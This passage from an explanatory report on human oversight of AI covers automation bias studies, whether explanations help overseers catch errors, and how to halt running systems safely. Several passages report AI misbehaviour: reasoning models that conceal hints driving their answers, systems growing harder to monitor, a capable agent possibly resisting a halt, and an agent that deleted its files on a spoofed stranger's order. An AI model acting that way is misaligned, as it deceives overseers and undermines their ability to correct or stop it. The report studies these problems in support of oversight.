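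Supervising an AI agent is harder still. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the overseer has to keep an accurate mental picture of the agent's actions from a large and varied stream of information. Some systems also act too fast for anyone to react, but the evidence on automation bias comes mostly from people who had time to think.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

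Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, like a radiologist who skims an unflagged scan and misses a bleed. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust — Too Much?*, a researcher recalls evacuation experiments in which people followed a robot through smoke and away from the exit, even though they could see the exit signs and the robot had already led some of them to the wrong room.

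Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

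Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six patients. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

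The harm per error was probably larger than that. If the wrong advice affected only the three patients it concerned, the average loss on those patients was about 28 points. And only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

System design can help where training fails. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) had proposed warnings of this kind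 because users often cannot independently check an output. But the other models can make the same error, as sometimes happened with the five that Fang and colleagues ran alongside a CT tool.

Wrong advice can do harm even when AI improves results overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Whether they did depended largely on the citations, since physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the model,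 compared with 23 of the other 25 cases.

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts received AI advice while estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. Time pressure did not change this rate but made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations.

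These low figures are shares of all cases, including those in which the AI was right, so they do not show that people catch most errors. If an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors miss half of those errors, automation bias causes errors in only 0.5% of all cases. The 64.6% that Chanda and colleagues report is more informative about oversight because it covers only cases in which the model was wrong and the physician had been right. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who read knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That share gives little indication of how many AI errors they caught.

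Doctors may also be more independent in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted with consultations in real clinics. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but it does not show that they would have noticed a serious mistake in an assessment.

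### Hiring and lending advice with a known bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with the kind of professionals Article 14 concerns. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done more sums or repaid more.

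Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the professionals who saw the generic AI's grades that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

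Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than to automation bias. The professionals often ignored the grades, and most would have earned more by always following them, but the biased grades still shifted their choices. They readily disagreed with the AI but were poor at telling whether it was fair. An employer therefore cannot take frequent overrides as proof that its recruiters are catching errors.

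The experiment was limited because the stakes were a few euros and the professionals knew much less about the applicants than a recruiter usually would. But in follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

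Unfairness is also harder to detect than a wrong diagnosis. Langer and colleagues point out that overseers need a standard of fairness before they can count anything as an error, and each choice may look unbiased on its own, as with the hiring tool.

### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Of 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human input. Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. The second approach fails if people use their discretion badly, as when US judges override recommendations to release defendants and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants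 with the same risk score. The third lacks a definition of "meaningful".

The more serious criticism is that such rules legitimise flawed systems. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, acknowledged that its tool made mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. If a judge follows a bad score, the developer and the agency that bought the tool can blame the judge, who did not choose the tool and may have had no way to tell that the score was wrong.

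Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could not use an untrustworthy algorithm just because a person would supervise it. The public would review the justification, and the agency could start using the algorithm only after democratic approval.

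In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux also looks to institutions, but starts from the way democracies handle power. Elections, courts and juries all assume that people in authority may be incompetent or corrupt, and these safeguards give citizens reason to trust the system as a whole. Laux applies the same idea to overseers through six principles:

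- Institutions justify their use of AI and their choice of overseers.
- Auditors serve for limited periods, so that they depend less on repeat business from the companies they check.
- Groups make some decisions instead of individuals.
- No single institution has too much power.
- Overseers are accountable, including before courts.
- Oversight is transparent.

These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to learn how a system works. Group decisions are more accurate only under some conditions. Three people who are each right 80% of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote about 90% of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent. Laux also notes that two people, the number Article 14 requires for biometric identification, are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments.

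Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but cautions that a written justification could give an illusion of certainty, because people disagree about what counts as a fair outcome, whereas deaths and injuries are uncontroversial measures of failure.

Defenders of oversight can also reply to Green that most of the experiments test people who make decisions with advice from AI, not people assigned to find its errors. In Baum and Laux's terms, the participants are in the loop. Someone who checks monthly figures for bias may do better than someone choosing between two applicants. This is plausible, but defenders need to test it, and passive monitoring has its own problems.

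Critics and defenders of human oversight agree on more than it seems. Green does not want to leave algorithms unsupervised, and few defenders think that any human can do the job. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, holds that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when nobody knows whether oversight works. Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This seems right for a high-stakes system whose safety depends on its overseers, since otherwise we would learn how often they catch errors only after people had been harmed by the ones they missed.

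### Where oversight has worked

Green's review includes a case in which human oversight worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. They had the authority to do so because the county gave supervisors full discretion over these decisions. They could also consider what the caller had told them, as well as the score.

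Independent evidence may also explain other good results. Pathologists can look at the tissue, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study wrote down their own answer before seeing the model's. Recording an opinion first gives overseers something to compare with the output, but it takes longer, and one overseer could not do it for 10,000 decisions a day. An organisation can reduce the number of cases by sending overseers only those the system is unsure about, but then they will never see the errors it makes with confidence.

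Overseers need time to notice errors, but time alone is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per patient, and wrong advice still misled them. Feedback should help overseers learn which outputs to distrust, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had none. However, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds. Overseers probably need to find out which errors they missed and why. This is hardest when nobody learns the right answer, as with a refused loan.

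### What a convincing test would measure

Testers should first measure the hit rate and false alarm rate of the people who will do the job, with their real workload, screens and targets. They should report the rates separately for different kinds of error, because an overseer who spots absurd outputs may miss errors that look plausible.

The share of errors in the test also matters. Advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial, and in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Overseers who meet an error in every second case have more reason to stay alert than those who meet one in a hundred, so such tests may overstate how many errors people catch in practice. But a test with a realistic share of errors takes a long time. If overseers catch about 70% of errors, testers need some 320 errors to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. If 1% of outputs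 are wrong, overseers have to review about 32,000, which takes nearly 270 hours at 30 seconds each. A large employer could spread this over several months of normal work by planting invented cases among the real ones, which would also show whether attention declines.

Testers should follow each error to its outcome, because an error counts as prevented only if someone corrected it before it did harm. They should record how long the overseer took to notice each error, how long the correction took, and how often managers reversed corrections. Occasional sessions without the AI would show whether overseers can still judge cases themselves.

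Finally, testers should compare the results of overseers working with the system against those of the system alone and of people working alone. A hospital or employer could also compare them with what the same staff could achieve in other ways. If ten people spend 83 hours a day to catch 70 errors, they might prevent more errors by checking a sample thoroughly and having the developer fix the faults they find.

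## Whether explanations help overseers decide when to intervene

An overseer who cannot easily judge an output herself needs other evidence that it is wrong, and an explanation might provide some. The explanation helps her decide when to intervene only if it makes wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones, which in signal detection theory means raising her sensitivity. An explanation that makes every output look more convincing only raises her threshold for intervening, so she catches fewer errors.

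### What an overseer may see

Suppose a loan officer reviews an AI system's estimates of which applicants will default. Explanations of those estimates could take several forms.

| Kind of explanation | What the officer might see | How software produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | A missed payment added 6 points to the estimated risk | A readable model contains the weights. For a black box, software varies the application slightly many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs |
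| Highlighted regions | The words in a supporting letter that affected the estimate most | Software hides parts of the text or image in turn and measures how much the output changes |
| Similar cases | Two past applicants with similar finances, and whether they repaid | Software searches past data for the closest matches |
| Stated confidence | "71% sure" | The model computes a score, which developers often have to adjust so that it matches how often the model is right |
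| Written reasoning | A paragraph that argues for refusing the loan | A language model writes it, either on the way to its answer or afterwards |

### Readable models and large mistakes

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, which ought to make mistakes easy to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the model's estimate. The estimates were the same for both groups, so only the presentation differed.

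The model badly overpriced one flat, which had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, because the formula added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the simplest formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, and in that sense they understood it. But in three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the estimate.

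Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's figures distracted people from the flat itself. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The formula also did no harm in the experiment where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. A warning, and perhaps a prior estimate, helped people notice the mistake more than seeing the full model did.

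### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Some earlier studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more.

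Some arithmetic shows how this works for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people accept a share *r* of its right outputs and a share *m* of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − m)

If an explanation raises both the share of correct AI recommendations that people accept (*r*) and the share of wrong ones they accept (*m*) by an amount *d*, their overall accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, people who accept 10 percentage points more of both its correct and wrong recommendations gain 7.4 percentage points of accuracy, even though they miss more errors. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it has made people worse overseers.

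Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's advice and its stated confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

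People who saw the AI's advice and stated confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Accuracy was 88% when the most influential words were also highlighted. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the advice and confidence alone in any of the tasks, even when an expert wrote or chose the explanations.

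This flat average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, which may have protected them from bad advice.

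Showing people similar cases may work better than showing them highlights. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text, in which similar cases were the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance. Unlike a highlighted word, which is mainly evidence about the model, a similar past applicant who repaid a loan is evidence about the new applicant.

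### Making people think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce overreliance (accepting wrong outputs): helping users understand the AI system, and making them consider the evidence for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the second approach with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. The AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

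Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. To encourage them to think first, three other groups had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. When the AI was wrong, people who worked without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the advice and explanation immediately did so 8% of the time, about the same as random guessing, and the three groups encouraged to think first did so 27% of the time.

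Explanations may not have caused the fall from 49% to 8%, because no group saw the advice without an explanation. The experiment is better evidence that thinking first helps people reject bad advice. But people who had to think first must also have rejected more good advice, because their overall accuracy was about the same as that of people who didn't. They also found the system more complex.

### What the meta-analyses found

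In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference.

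Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds in pictures and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

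Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers help most with tasks they could do better than the system. This is a problem because organisations often automate the tasks that machines do better, as Bainbridge observed.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update to the meta-analysis, found the same pattern for generative AI. It used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first study. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The average loss in the first study might have reflected older systems, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall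 effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The update's one encouraging result for explanations is that experiments in which the AI gave them showed larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that the associations do not establish causes. They report no similar association when performance is compared with the better of people alone or AI alone. By the arithmetic above, gains over people alone would also be larger if explanations simply made people agree more with an accurate AI.

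### Explanations that language models write

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw its written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their accuracy. The model was right only about 70% of the time, so a small rise in indiscriminate agreement would hardly have affected accuracy.

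*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares several kinds of written reasoning. A reasoning model writes a trace, a long series of intermediate steps, before it answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary instead of the trace. A model can also justify an answer after the fact, and it can argue for one side or both.

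The researchers gave high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve alone. The AI answered half the problems incorrectly. Each of the five groups had only 25 people. The last column below gives d′, the measure of sensitivity, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
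|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The answer and the reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| The answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this, because the reasoning trace improved it at least as much. The trace helped people to recognise right answers but not to reject wrong ones, whereas the two-sided arguments helped a little with both. The share of wrong answers people accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments, but this could be chance. Two-sided arguments are worth testing on real overseers, but this experiment is too small to show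 that they work.

The most favourable result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the model's 60%. The group with explanations accepted more right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), so the explanations did more than make people agree with the model.

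Each group had 20 people, so this result needs repeating. The paper also prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one is probably a mistake. Even the best group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations brought no statistically significant improvement. People who saw them corrected 16.2% of the model's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option, though that difference was not statistically significant either.

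On balance, the experiments up to late 2026 give no general reason to expect that an explanation will help an overseer catch errors. Explanations usually make people accept more of a system's outputs, but only sometimes help them pick out the wrong ones. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, and professionals might do better. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also gave up right answers when they thought a cited source supported the model.

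### Competence and the cost of checking

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which improves simply because an explanation is present. An experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits this account. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, with the AI's answer, and with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation.

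*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people decide whether to check an AI's output by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the original task gives them no reason to check. For example, reading an argument about a short passage can take as long as reading the passage.

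In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted the AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. As mazes became harder, explanations reduced this overreliance, because following the AI's explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when the researchers paid more for right answers.

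The time each check takes matters even more when errors are rare. If one output in 100 is wrong, an overseer who spends 30 seconds on each output encounters an error about every 50 minutes. If an explanation cut the check to 5 seconds, she would encounter one about every 8 minutes. But if she has to read the explanation and then examine the case anyway, the check takes longer than it would without the explanation.

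*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that the explanations let them verify the AI's answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In the 5 where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining 3, people did just as well with the AI's advice and stated confidence but no explanation. These results support the claim, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and five successes is a small number.

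The theory also helps explain the mixed results with language models. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text, but may find it harder to match a written description to the shapes in a visual puzzle. The theory does not explain why Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong answers, although those explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have left readers little to check.

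An explanation may also make one answer easy to check and the opposite answer hard to check. A highlighted route through a maze proves that a way out exists, but a route that runs into a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, if a CT tool marked the spot where it detected a bleed, a radiologist could look there and quickly dismiss a false alarm. If the tool missed a bleed, there would be no mark to check, and the radiologist would have to read the whole scan. Explanations of this kind help overseers more with false alarms than with missed cases.

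An overseer can't verify some decisions when they are made, whatever the explanation. A loan officer can check that an applicant missed a payment, but not that the applicant will default next year. She has to rely on a test record to know how well such facts predict default.

### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it states what drove the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) applies this definition to language models, counting a reasoning trace as faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions. For example, if an AI highlights a route that leads out of a maze, it does not matter how the AI found it.

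Checking the facts in an explanation is enough when the overseer only needs to know whether the answer is correct, but not when the reason itself could be the problem. For example, a hiring tool might give low scores to applicants who had taken parental leave, and a language model might attribute one of those scores to a lack of forklift experience. A recruiter who checked the application and found no forklift experience could then approve the score without discovering the discrimination.

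People cannot reliably recognise an unfaithful explanation by reading it. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones. But researchers can detect unfaithfulness by experiment. For example, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints in questions, selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, and counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both companies have since replaced these models.

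*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting text directly into models' reasoning traces changed their answers. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in more than 90% of the cases with extreme hints. The 2025 figures describe reasoning that models wrote before they answered, while this one describes what they wrote when questioned afterwards, so comparing them does not show whether models have become more or less faithful. But evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor.

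The newer result gives overseers a reason to distrust a model's answer to "Why did you do that?" The original trace is better evidence because it can influence the output, but it may still leave out something important. In the hiring example, it would be more reliable to remove the parental leave from the application and rerun the tool. The bank could do the same with an applicant's district.

### Which users explanations serve best

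Developers have the clearest use for explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the flat with three bathrooms as a test because their model gave bathrooms a large weight, which suggested that it would get the price of such a flat wrong. Seeing the model's formula made participants worse at spotting this mistake, but the researchers could use it to predict the mistake because they knew how the model worked, had time to study it, and could test their suspicion. A developer who finds such a fault can also correct it for every future case.

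Auditors share some of these advantages. People who do systemic oversight, or what Gaube and colleagues call compliance oversight (enforcing laws and contracts), can spend days on one model and compare its explanations with the results of reruns. This gives them a chance to detect unfaithful explanations. But the experiments described here tested people deciding one case at a time, so the argument that explanations help auditors relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

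Affected people need explanations mainly to contest decisions. A rejected loan applicant can check some facts more easily than any overseer, because she knows whether she missed a payment. But she needs a faithful explanation to find an unfair reason, and she usually can't test whether it is faithful because she has no access to the model.

Overseers who work in real time benefit least from explanations, because they have little time for each case and see mostly correct outputs. For them, a useful explanation points to something they can check quickly, such as a line in an application or a spot on a scan. When there is nothing they can check quickly, they may gain more from a warning that the case is unusual, or from recording their own judgment before they see the output.

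A provider subject to Article 14 therefore cannot assume that adding an explanation makes oversight more effective. It could test this by planting errors among a hiring tool's outputs and showing explanations to only half the recruiters. If the recruiters with explanations feel more confident but catch no more errors, the provider should change the explanations or show them only to the people who audit and repair the tool.

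## Whether a running AI system can be halted safely

An overseer who notices a serious fault may need to halt the whole system, because correcting one output would leave the fault in place. Whether that is safe depends on what the system is doing and what else relies on it. Engineers have dealt with this problem in machines for much longer than in AI.

### How machines stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine:

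- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and keeps the power on.

Cutting the power at once is the simplest method, but not always the safest. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning without power, when its motor could have braked it in seconds. An electromagnet on a crane drops its load when the power fails. Keeping the power on suits a robot arm holding something heavy, but the arm could start moving again if the fault is in its controls. For this reason, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

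IT staff can kill an AI agent's program in the middle of a task, let it finish the current transaction before shutting it down, or pause it with its logins and unfinished tasks intact. Killing the program may leave a payment recorded in one database but not in another. Letting it finish means relying on a faulty program for a little longer. A paused program is easy to restart, but it keeps all its access.

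Machine-safety standards treat an emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not as a substitute. A guard over a blade protects people all the time, whereas a stop button works only once somebody notices the danger and presses it, by which time the blade may have injured someone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law and engineering halt dangerous technology, likewise treats a stop as a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have failed.

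### Escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents

Perez describes four paradigms of stopping, each with its own difficulties. The simplest is the escalator, where anyone can see the danger, anyone is allowed to press the stop button, and stopping is usually safe.

Even this kind of stop can fail because nobody uses it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. One rescue is weak evidence that the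 campaign worked, but such campaigns cost little.

A more prominent stop button on an escalator is also more likely to be misused, and an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly is dangerous. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in check, so closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the leak or explosion that operators are trying to prevent. Engineers therefore design the shutdown sequence in advance. If a sensor reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system closes valves in a set order, and relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. In many plants, losing power or a signal also triggers the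 shutdown.

These protections depend on people interpreting warnings correctly and on the safety system being sound. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, high-pressure alarms went off, but the operators blamed them on a common problem with condensate in the pipes. A release of toxic gas killed four workers. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

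A halted train blocks the line for the train behind it. Under an 1898 London rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. An approaching train would set them off, warning its driver to stop. Railways now mostly rely on radio, telephones and signals.

When someone pulls a passenger alarm between stations on a modern train, it sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that their message had arrived.

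Perez's fourth paradigm, a system of AI agents, can combine all these difficulties. Its parts may run on several companies' computers, an abrupt halt may do harm, and the person who sees the problem may have no stop button. Unlike an escalator or a train, a capable agent might also try to prevent the halt.

### The steps of a stop

Stopping a system and recovering from the fault takes six steps:

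1. **Detect:** a person or a monitor notices the fault.
2. **Decide:** somebody, or a rule set in advance, determines that the system should stop.
3. **Transmit:** the order reaches whoever or whatever can carry it out.
4. **Halt:** the harmful activity ends.
5. **Reach a safe state:** the halted system can cause no further harm.
6. **Undo:** people reverse whatever they can of the harm already done.

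A failure at one step can make success at the others useless. Pilots, for example, are trained to recognise an unstable landing approach and required to abandon it, but Perez cites a 2017 report that they abandon only about 3% of these approaches, a failure of decision rather than detection.

A stop order must also come from someone authorized to give it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can exploit an agent that accepts stop orders from anyone.

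A rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 showed that halting a system does not necessarily make it safe. An engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. The hand brakes were too weak to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

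The stationary train was safe only while its locomotive kept running. A halted AI system can have similar hidden dependencies. If staff stop an agent by blocking its network address, it remains harmless only as long as the block stays in place and the agent has no other address. Ideally, a halted system stays safe without relying on anything else. If it does rely on something, staff must know what that is and who is responsible for maintaining it.

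If a fault causes harm at a steady rate of *r* per minute, the total is roughly

r × (time to detect + decide + transmit + halt) + s − u

where *s* is the harm caused by the halt itself and *u* is the harm that people later undo. A button that works in one second instead of ten makes little difference if people spend half an hour deciding whether to press it.

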